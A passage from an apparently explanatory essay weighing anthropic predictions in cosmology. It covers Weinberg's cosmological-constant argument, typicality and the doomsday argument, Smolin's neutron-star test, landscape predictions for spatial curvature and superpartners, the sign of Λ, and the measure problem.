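The prediction was not entirely blind, however. Weinberg's 1987 paper had suggested a Λ close to the density of matter when the earliest galaxies formed. Ten years later, astronomers had found galaxies so old that this would have meant a Λ more than 125 times the present density of matter, which observations had ruled out. Martel and colleagues therefore used typical galaxies instead of the earliest ones. The correction was sensible, because few observers would live in a universe where galaxies barely form. But they made it when several lines of evidence already suggested a Λ of up to three times the density of matter.

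Even so, the result should have changed people's minds. The measured value of Λ is impossible if a law makes Λ exactly zero, and it has a probability of around 10^-120 if there is a single universe with a random Λ. With anthropic selection and a flat prior, the probability is roughly one in ten. Susskind was right that this was a real test, and that selection did better than the rival most physicists believed in. The comparison leaves out any unknown law that would fix a small positive Λ, because nobody can calculate what such a law would predict. Weinberg's success was also not the only one. Smolin notes that Rafael Sorkin had predicted the right order of magnitude from causal sets, an approach to quantum gravity with no anthropic element.

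### When more than Λ varies

Smolin's best objection concerns Q, the size of the density fluctuations in the early universe, which is about 10^-5 in ours. Larger fluctuations collapse earlier, when matter is denser, so they can withstand a larger Λ. The upper limit on Λ rises as the cube of Q, so fluctuations ten times as large raise it a thousandfold. Q depends on the properties of the field that drove inflation, and Smolin found it hard to imagine a theory in which the constants vary but Q does not.

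In *Anthropic Distribution for Cosmological Constant and Primordial Density Perturbations*, Graesser, Hsu and colleagues let both Λ and Q, the size of the density perturbations, vary. They allowed Q to be up to 10 or 15 times larger or smaller than ours and tried two priors for it. The chance of a Λ as low as ours fell to between 0.01% and 0.3% across eight results, and Smolin's figure of one in ten thousand is the lowest of these. But a prior that falls off as 1/Q³ brings the chance back up to between 5% and 7%.

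Weinberg answered, following Garriga and Vilenkin, that galaxy formation constrains the ratio Λ/Q³ rather than Λ alone. Our universe has a typical value of that ratio even if Q varies. Graesser and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that it does not explain why Λ and Q are both so small. *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* (2015) lists the same problem among the shortcomings of Weinberg's argument. Larger values of both should be more common unless the prior favors a small Q or life becomes impossible at a Q only slightly above ours. The second possibility is plausible because, if Q were above 10^-4, stars might pass close enough to one another to disrupt planets' orbits before intelligent life could evolve. But nobody has derived the prior for Q from string theory, so neither the one-in-twenty figure nor the one-in-ten-thousand figure is a prediction of the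 landscape.

Later work on star formation has made the fit worse even with Q fixed. In 2018 Luke Barnes and colleagues simulated universes with a Λ up to 300 times ours. They found that a tenfold increase hardly affects star formation, which peaks before the accelerated expansion begins. In 2024 Daniele Sorini, John Peacock and Lucas Lombriser calculated how much ordinary matter turns into stars over the lifetime of a universe. If the prior is flat and the number of observers is proportional to the number of stars, the median Λ is more than 500 times ours, and the chance of a value as low as ours is 0.5%.

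*Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* instead weights each vacuum by the entropy that matter produces within one causally connected region, and the result fits the observed Λ well. But this proposal came years after the measurement, so Smolin's complaint that theorists can keep adjusting their assumptions until the answer fits has some force here.

### Typical members of what class?

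All these percentages depend on the assumption that we are a random member of some class of observers, called the reference class. Vilenkin called this typicality assumption the principle of mediocrity. The prediction needs it because, if we could just as well be unusual, a Λ far below the average would not be surprising. The limit from galaxies does not depend on it.

The choice of class also changes the expected value of Λ. Martel and colleagues had to decide how large a clump of matter must be to produce observers. If small star clusters were enough, the expected value would be higher and the observed value would look less typical. Vilenkin found that the expected value would far exceed the observed one if early galaxies produced observers as readily as late galaxies do. He had warned in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature* that predictions based on mediocrity are "not guaranteed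 to be correct".

Susskind illustrated the danger of a badly chosen reference class with Gregor Samsa, the man in Kafka's story who wakes up as an insect. He imagined Samsa reasoning that he must be a bacterium, since bacteria outnumber everything else by a factor of trillions. Samsa overlooks that bacteria cannot wonder what they are. He would do better to conclude that he is probably not the queen of England. Susskind aimed the joke at Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, which he criticized for assuming that we live in the most common kind of universe. Smolin replied that in his theory the common universes are also the ones suited to life. The joke supports a modest use of typicality, in which we first exclude everything that could not ask the question.

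Smolin thought even the assumption that we are typical was unreliable. He asked whether he lived in the most populous city or country on Earth, belonged to the largest ethnic group and had a typical income, and the answer was no each time. People are typical in some classes and not in others, so little follows from the assumption until someone specifies the class.

### The doomsday comparison

Smolin's main example was the doomsday argument. Its proponents assume that each of us is a typical member of the class of all humans who will ever live, and infer that roughly as many people will live after us as before us. Because the population has grown exponentially, it would have to start falling steeply within our lifetimes.

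As a check, Smolin pointed out that anyone alive in the past ten thousand years could have used the same argument. The earliest of them would have been wrong, because far more people have lived since their time than before it. He concluded that the argument gives a false answer in every case we can check.

This check is biased because it can find only failures. Suppose that 200 billion people will eventually live and that each predicts, "At most nine times as many people will come after me as came before me." The first 20 billion are wrong and the other 180 billion are right, so the prediction is correct 90% of the time. If somebody checks the record when 100 billion people have been born, the prediction has already failed for the first 10 billion, but it can't yet be confirmed for anyone because nobody knows how many people are still to come.

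Removing Smolin's evidence does not make the doomsday argument sound. He also objected that we have no idea how many people will live in the future, so we cannot tell whether we are typical. That objection still holds, but it is weaker against Weinberg's argument. A multiverse theory is supposed to give the frequency of each value of Λ, and the physics of galaxies then gives at least a rough idea of how many observers each value allows. The doomsday argument has no comparable basis for estimating how many people will live in the future.

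### Humans and jovians

Hartle and Srednicki made a deeper criticism in *Are We Typical?* (2007). They imagined two theories, one predicting that intelligent beings probably live in Jupiter's atmosphere and the other that none do. Jupiter is so large that these jovians would greatly outnumber us. If there were a thousand jovians for every human, a randomly chosen intelligent being would be human only once in 1,001 cases. If we assume that we are typical, the fact that we are human would then favor the theory without jovians by about a thousand to one, before anyone had looked at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki called that absurd. They gave the name "selection fallacy" to calculating as if we had been drawn at random from a pool of intelligent beings, when no such drawing took place.

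They proposed instead to ask how probable it is, according to each theory, that our data exist at least once. In their simplified universe, a series of cycles are each either red or blue, and each has a probability p of containing an observer. If n of the cycles are red, the probability that somebody sees red is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and p is one half. If one theory makes all the cycles red and the other makes only ten red, the probability that somebody sees red is practically 100% under the first and 99.9% under the second. Seeing red therefore gives us almost no evidence about which theory is true, even though 99% of observers would see blue under the second.

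Hartle and Srednicki objected to treating us as a random draw from all observers. Rejecting that assumption would ruin Weinberg's prediction, because in eternal inflation every habitable value of Λ has observers who measure it, so our measurement could not count against the theory however untypical it was. Hartle and Srednicki did accept the assumption that the number of observers is proportional to the number of galaxies, as long as theorists state it openly.

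The best reply is that their rule would also prevent ordinary experiments from testing theories. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) considers a universe large enough to contain a great many laboratories. Every result that a theory permits, however improbable, will occur in one of them, so under their rule no result could refute the theory. Building a second laboratory would even weaken the evidence from the first. Vilenkin makes the related point in *Perspectives in cosmology* (2009) that cosmologists already assume typicality whenever they make statistical predictions about the microwave background.

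Both sides are partly right. It would be foolish to decide whether jovians exist without looking at Jupiter. But in a large universe, we can learn from an experiment only if we assume that our result is not highly unusual among the results of everyone who does the same experiment. Weinberg needs a similar assumption because his reference class consists of astronomers who measure Λ. The argument about experiments does not establish which galaxies contain astronomers, though, and the numbers depend on that. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) concludes that we may be typical but have no good reason to assert it. Srednicki and Hartle later suggested a more careful procedure, which *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) develops. It tests the theory, the reference class and the typicality assumption together, so any of the three could be responsible for a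 failed test.

### If dark energy is changing

Weinberg's prediction was about a constant, but recent surveys have raised doubts about whether dark energy, which causes the accelerating expansion, is constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which runs a galaxy survey in Arizona, combined its map of the universe with data on supernovae and the microwave background. The combined data favored weakening dark energy over a constant at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the set of supernovae. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Later that year the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its supernovae, which had given the highest figure, and this lowered the figure from 4.2 to 3.2.

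If dark energy were confirmed to change over time, the limit from galaxy formation would stay much the same. *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* (2008) notes that the reasoning is nearly the same for changing dark energy, because too much of it too early can also stop galaxies forming. The original puzzle would remain too. The usual model is a field that slowly rolls down a slope. Weinberg pointed out that such models do not explain why the energy is almost zero where the field comes to rest, or why it has become comparable to the density of matter only recently.

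His prediction would be less impressive, however. It stood out because most physicists had expected Λ to be exactly zero and were apparently wrong. If the dark energy we observe belongs to a field that is still rolling, the energy of empty space may turn out to be zero once the field has settled. Anthropic selection could still explain why the present energy is small enough for galaxies to form, but the observed dark energy would no longer be evidence against an unknown law that makes Λ vanish.

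## Four other predictions and how they fared

The dispute involved predictions besides Weinberg's. Smolin said that a single heavy neutron star could refute his theory of many universes. Susskind and three coauthors derived the curvature of space from the way pocket universes form. Other physicists asked what the landscape implies about undiscovered particles and the sign of Λ.

### The heaviest neutron stars

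In cosmological natural selection, Smolin's alternative to anthropic selection, matter that falls into a black hole rebounds and becomes a new expanding universe whose constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes with many black holes have many offspring, so after many generations most universes have constants close to a local peak in black-hole production. Smolin concluded that almost any small change in our constants should reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same.

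Smolin's theory explains why carbon is plentiful, because carbon compounds cool and shield the gas clouds in which massive stars form. But life needs carbon too, so its abundance can't distinguish the theory from an anthropic explanation. Smolin needed a constant that affects black holes but not life, and he chose the mass of the strange quark, a particle that ordinary atoms do not contain.

When a massive star runs out of fuel, its core collapses. A core below a certain mass limit becomes a neutron star, and a heavier one becomes a black hole, so a lower limit means more black holes. Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown had proposed that neutron stars contain kaons, particles that include a strange quark. A kaon's effective mass falls as the surrounding matter gets denser. If it falls far enough, electrons turn into kaons, which collect in their lowest energy state and make the star easier to compress,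 so it can support less weight. Bethe and Brown calculated that this lowers the limit to about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun, from a value that is almost certainly above 2 without kaons.

Kaons appear in neutron stars only if the strange quark is lighter than some critical mass, and Smolin's theory implies that it is. A neutron star too heavy to contain kaons would show that the quark is heavier than that. Making the quark lighter would then produce more black holes, which would contradict the theory.

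Smolin wrote in *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997) that any neutron star above 1.5 solar masses would be troubling and that one of 2.5 would certainly refute his theory. He repeated these figures in 2004. The often-quoted figure of 1.6 comes from his 2006 paper, *The status of cosmological natural selection*. Brown, Lee and Rho wrote in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008) that a star of about 2 solar masses would put both the kaon theory and Smolin's in serious doubt or simply falsify them. One pulsar, a spinning neutron star that emits regular radio pulses, had seemed to do so at 2.1 solar masses, until the astronomers who measured it revised its mass to 1.26.

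Astronomers soon found heavier stars, including one measured by 2012 at 1.97 solar masses. Smolin (2012), in *A perspective on the landscape problem*, replied that newer calculations allowed kaon stars of up to 2 solar masses, and he raised his limit to that figure. He accepted that stars of around 2.4 solar masses, which some less precise observations suggested, would contradict the theory if confirmed.

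Radio astronomers can weigh some pulsars by timing how much a companion star's gravity delays the pulses. *Leveraging differentiable programming in the inverse problem of neutron stars* (2025) lists the 2012 star, PSR J1614−2230, at 1.937 ± 0.014 solar masses. *Multipolar Magnetic-Field Inference for PSR J0740+6620 with Neural-Network-Accelerated NICER Pulse-Profile Modeling* (2026) gives 2.08 ± 0.07 for another, PSR J0740+6620. The most serious challenge to Smolin's revised limit is PSR J0952−0607, which Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, put at 2.35 ± 0.11, about three standard deviations above the limit. Their method is less direct because it relies on the companion's light, and they say some uncertainty remains. In November 2026, *Discovery of a likely supermassive neutron star in a remarkably wide binary* (2026) added another candidate.

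The prediction has probably failed, although no well-measured neutron star has reached 2.5 solar masses, the mass at which Smolin said the failure would be beyond doubt. An appendix to *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) says that, taken at face value, Smolin's tests have arguably falsified the theory. It also calls the neutron-star limit blurry, because kaons might add only a few black holes to the total. Brown and colleagues' theory, however, gives about five times as many light black holes as the standard one.

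Smolin could say that the strange quark's mass is tied to other constants and cannot vary alone, but in 2004 he had dismissed that argument as an ad hoc rescue unless independent evidence supported it. The episode still supports his broader claim that a theory of many universes can make predictions that might fail. It also shows how much a "definite" prediction can depend on uncertain nuclear physics, since that uncertainty allowed the limit to rise from 1.5 to 2 as astronomers found heavier stars.

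### Susskind's objections to Smolin's theory

Susskind's objections, in *Cosmic Natural Selection* (2004), did not depend on neutron stars. He asked how black holes should be counted. If two merge, they might count as one parent or two. If all the stars in a galaxy eventually fall into the black hole at its center, most of the count disappears. In string theory, black holes are highly excited strings, so perhaps every particle should count.

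He also doubted that the changes between generations could be small, because neighboring valleys in the landscape usually have very different energies and a rebound would start at enormous density. He compared this to rolling a bowling ball to the top of a high mountain and expecting it to come down in one of the few valleys with almost the same altitude as the one it left. Finally, physicists had come to believe that black holes do not destroy information. Susskind argued that all the information about the parent must then stay outside the black hole, so the new universe could not inherit its parent's constants and natural selection could not occur.

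These are serious objections, but they depend on string theory and on an unsettled account of black holes. Smolin's theory does need some way for constants to pass through a rebound nearly unchanged, and nobody has derived one.

Susskind's other complaint was that eternal inflation produces universes far faster than black holes do. If the most prolific universes were the most common, he argued, we should see the largest possible Λ. Smolin replied that both processes could operate, and that his argument applies only to universes with a long line of black-hole ancestors. But he then has to assume that ours is one of them, and he had criticized anthropic theorists for choosing a convenient class of universes in much the same way.

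Vilenkin argued instead that a universe with a positive Λ expands forever, and that random fluctuations in its empty space would eventually produce far more black holes than stars ever did. A slightly larger Λ would produce even more, so our universe cannot be at a peak of black hole production. Smolin answered that this assumes today's laws hold over times some 10^60 times longer than any we have tested. He was right to treat the argument as much weaker evidence than a heavy pulsar.

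### The curvature of space

*Observational Consequences of a Landscape*, a 2005 paper by Freivogel, Kleban, Susskind and colleagues, argued that our universe should have negative curvature, which means that the angles of a very large triangle would add up to less than 180 degrees. The paper assumed that our universe began as a bubble that formed by tunnelling. Because the bubble's wall spreads at nearly the speed of light, the places inside that have reached the same age form a hyperboloid. To people inside, this infinite, negatively curved surface is all of space at one moment.

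Inflation stretches negative curvature until it is hard to detect. Such curvature hinders galaxy formation much as a positive Λ does. Cosmologists measure inflation in e-folds, each an expansion by a factor of about 2.7. Freivogel and colleagues calculated that even dwarf galaxies need about 59.5 e-folds to form. Observations at the time required at least 62.

To estimate the actual number, N, they assumed that the quantities controlling inflation are spread evenly over the landscape. The probability of N e-folds then falls as 1/N⁴, and the probability of more than N as 1/N³. Across all universes, with or without galaxies, the chance of at least 62 e-folds is about 10^-11.5. Among universes with galaxies, it is (59.5/62)³, or about 88%. If there are at least 62, the chance that there are no more than 64 is 1 − (62/64)³, or about 9%.

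Cosmologists usually express the result as Ω_k, which is zero for flat space and positive for negative curvature. Ω_k falls from about 0.02 at 62 e-folds to about 0.0004 at 64. Freivogel and colleagues therefore put the chance of potentially detectable curvature at roughly one in ten. In a follow-up, Freivogel, Kleban and colleagues (2014) said the odds had improved after an apparent detection of gravitational waves from inflation, but that signal turned out to come largely from dust in our galaxy.

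Clear positive curvature would refute the prediction. *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012) puts the threshold at an Ω_k of about −0.0001. Below that value, no form of eternal inflation could have immediately preceded our universe. An Ω_k above +0.0001 would rule out only the slow-roll form, in which fluctuations rather than tunnelling keep inflation going.

The newest combined measurements lean slightly toward negative curvature:

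| Source | Ω_k | Distance from flat |
|---|---|---|
| *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) | 0.0019 ± 0.0015 | 1.3σ |
| *SPT-3G D1* (2025) | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 | 2.5σ |
| *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) | 0.0021 ± 0.0011 | about 2σ |

All three combine the microwave background with maps of galaxies, so they share much of their data and are not independent confirmations. The microwave background alone slightly favors positive curvature instead, with an Ω_k of about −0.009 ± 0.006 in *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025). *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a 2.4σ preference for negative curvature, which falls below 2σ under another treatment of the microwave data.

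If the DESI value held up, it would correspond to about 63 e-folds, within the range that Freivogel and colleagues hoped astronomers could reach. It might also weaken the case that dark energy changes over time. *It's All Ok* (2025) points out that slight negative curvature eases the mismatch between DESI's maps and the microwave background, and that mismatch is part of the evidence for changing dark energy.

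For now, the data neither confirm nor contradict the prediction. A flat result would not count against it, because the calculation gave about a 90% chance of more than 64 e-folds. Confirmed negative curvature would be encouraging, but a short period of inflation could leave such curvature even if no tunnelling had occurred, and the curvature would not show that the constants differ in other bubbles.

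### Superpartners

If supersymmetry holds in our world, something must break it, because nobody has found partners with the same masses as the known particles. The energy M at which it breaks roughly determines the partners' masses. Banks and colleagues doubted the landscape, but they assumed it exists and tried to work out which value of M it favors.

Supersymmetry cancels most of the vacuum energy from quantum effects above M, leaving a remainder of order M⁴. If the remainders are spread evenly, the fraction of vacua with a Λ as small as ours is about Λ/M⁴. The weak scale μ, the energy that sets the masses of the particles carrying the weak nuclear force, must also be small, which adds a factor of μ²/M². The fraction of suitable vacua is therefore

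Λμ²/M⁶

If M is low, both coincidences can be much less exact. Banks and colleagues estimated that about one vacuum in 10^154 is suitable without supersymmetry. If supersymmetry breaks at around 10 TeV (ten trillion electronvolts), the estimate rises to about one in 10^103, even after allowing for how rarely such breaking occurs. They concluded that the landscape probably predicts superpartners at energies that colliders can reach.

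They saw this as a problem for the landscape. Low-energy supersymmetry gives protons new ways to decay. Life requires protons to last only about 10^16 years on average, but experiments show that they last at least 10^32 years. If anthropic selection were the only reason for long-lived protons, we should expect them to decay much sooner. Banks and colleagues raised a similar problem about θ, an angle in the theory of the strong nuclear force. θ is below 10^-9, though life would apparently tolerate a much larger value.

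Susskind called the criticism "quite serious", but replied in his 2004 paper *Supersymmetry Breaking in the Anthropic Landscape* that it left out a factor. The formula gives the chance of a suitable Λ and weak scale for a given M. Under Bayes's theorem, finding the most likely M requires multiplying that chance by P(M), the share of all vacua in which supersymmetry breaks at M.

He illustrated this with the antibranes of the KKLT construction. Suppose that each adds the same amount to M and that the extra dimensions have several throats to hold them. Ten antibranes can go into three throats in 66 ways, and twenty in 231 ways. With n throats, the number of ways grows roughly as M^(n−1). With seven throats it grows as M⁶, which cancels the 1/M⁶ in the formula. Suitable vacua are then spread evenly over all values of M, so most have a high M.

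In a note added later, Susskind accepted a stronger argument from the physicist Michael Douglas. The flux energies range over the whole Planck scale, so a small Λ is equally unlikely whatever M is. This removes four of the six powers of M and might remove the other two as well. High-energy supersymmetry breaking could then be favored even without extra throats.

The Large Hadron Collider has found no superpartners. In the simplest models, its searches rule out gluinos, the partners of the particles that bind quarks together, up to about 2 TeV. This counts against the estimate by Banks and colleagues, who thought the number of suitable vacua falls roughly as the square of M. Every tenfold increase in M without a discovery therefore makes their estimate about a hundred times less plausible. If the estimate fails, that refutes their way of counting vacua but doesn't refute the landscape.

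Susskind took less risk. Finding light superpartners would have been awkward for him, but he said only that high-energy supersymmetry breaking may be favored, and he did not know how many throats a typical vacuum has. Between them, the two calculations allowed either result at the collider. Smolin's complaint is fair on this question, because nobody had fixed the distribution of vacua before the experiment.

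### The sign of the cosmological constant

Ellis and Smolin (2009), in *The weak anthropic principle and the landscape of string theory*, thought they had found a prediction that did not depend on such details. String theorists had estimated that there are about 10^500 vacua with positive Λ, and had found evidence of infinitely many with negative Λ, whose values accumulate near zero. Life seems about as likely with a slightly negative Λ as with a slightly positive one, since a universe with a small negative Λ takes a long time to collapse. Ellis and Smolin therefore argued that a randomly chosen inhabited universe should have a negative Λ, but ours has a positive one.

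In slightly simplified form, their calculation is

P(Λ > 0) = Σ₊fᵢ / (Σ₊fᵢ + Σ₋fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the weight of vacuum i, or how likely it is to contain intelligent life. Σ₊ adds the weights of the habitable vacua with positive Λ, and Σ₋ does the same for negative Λ. Ellis and Smolin split each weight into a part that depends on Λ and a part, wᵢ, that depends on everything else. They assumed wᵢ never falls below some fixed minimum in any habitable vacuum. Σ₊ is then finite and Σ₋ infinite, so the probability of a positive Λ is zero.

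The conclusion depends on that minimum weight. Suppose there are 1,000 positive vacua, each with a weight of 1. If every negative vacuum has a weight of at least 0.001, the first million of them match the positive ones, and the rest far outweigh them. But if the negative weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, they add up to only 2, and the probability of a positive Λ is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. The weights have to shrink fast enough, because weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink, but their sum grows without limit.

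A fixed minimum is reasonable for the chance that life arises in a habitable universe. But the formula counts each vacuum once, and inflation may produce some vacua far more often than others, so each weight should also include how often its vacuum occurs. In any proper probability distribution, these frequencies add up to 1, so infinitely many of them cannot all exceed a fixed positive minimum. The assumption therefore fails once the weights include them.

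Ellis and Smolin's method would also let observers in every vacuum declare string theory refuted. They used it to show that the theory has zero probability of matching all our observations, because only finitely many vacua are thought to match them. But any finite group of vacua in an infinite landscape has zero probability by the same reasoning.

There are physical objections too. In 2012 Smolin, crediting conversations with Freivogel, conceded that the infinite set consists of supersymmetric vacua whose extra dimensions are not small. Electrons there would turn into their supersymmetric partners, leaving no complex chemistry. He thought the argument might still work if supersymmetry broke at lower energies in a finite fraction of these vacua, but nobody has shown that it does. Banks (2012), in *The Top 10^500 Reasons Not To Believe in the String Landscape*, argued that each of these vacua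 is a separate theory, with no transitions between them. If he is right, inflation would never produce them, but his argument counts equally against Susskind's landscape.

The count of positive vacua is no more certain, since detailed searches have so far found only a few dozen candidates, none of them confirmed. Ellis and Smolin said that their conclusion would change if the counts changed. For now, the observed sign of Λ is not good evidence against anthropic selection.

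### The measure problem

We could settle the weights if we knew how often inflation produces each vacuum, but eternal inflation produces infinitely many regions of every kind it produces at all. When there are infinitely many of two kinds of thing, the ratio between them depends on the order in which we count them. If we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them seem to be even. If we list two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, only a third of the list is even, though we never run out of either kind.

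Cosmologists usually try to avoid this by counting the regions that form before some cutoff time and then letting the cutoff grow. The choice of clock matters in eternal inflation, though it would hardly matter with ordinary populations. The number of regions grows exponentially, so most of them form close to the cutoff, and changing the clock changes which ones are included however late the cutoff is.

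*4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) proposes one such clock, based on the volume of spacetime, and compares its prediction for curvature with that of a rival clock based on how far space has expanded. Freivogel and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside, so their estimate of a one-in-ten chance of detectable curvature is provisional. The estimates for superpartners have the same weakness, because they count vacua rather than the regions that inflation produces.

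Physicists have proposed many measures and agreed on none. Smolin argued in 2012 that even a measure free of paradoxes would be no evidence for eternal inflation, since theorists would have chosen it to get the answers they wanted. But observation does limit the choice. The most obvious clock for a measure is a local observer's watch. With that clock, new regions multiply so fast that observers who evolve slightly sooner after their own Big Bang vastly outnumber those who evolve later. We should then find ourselves in a much younger universe than we do, so cosmologists rejected that measure.
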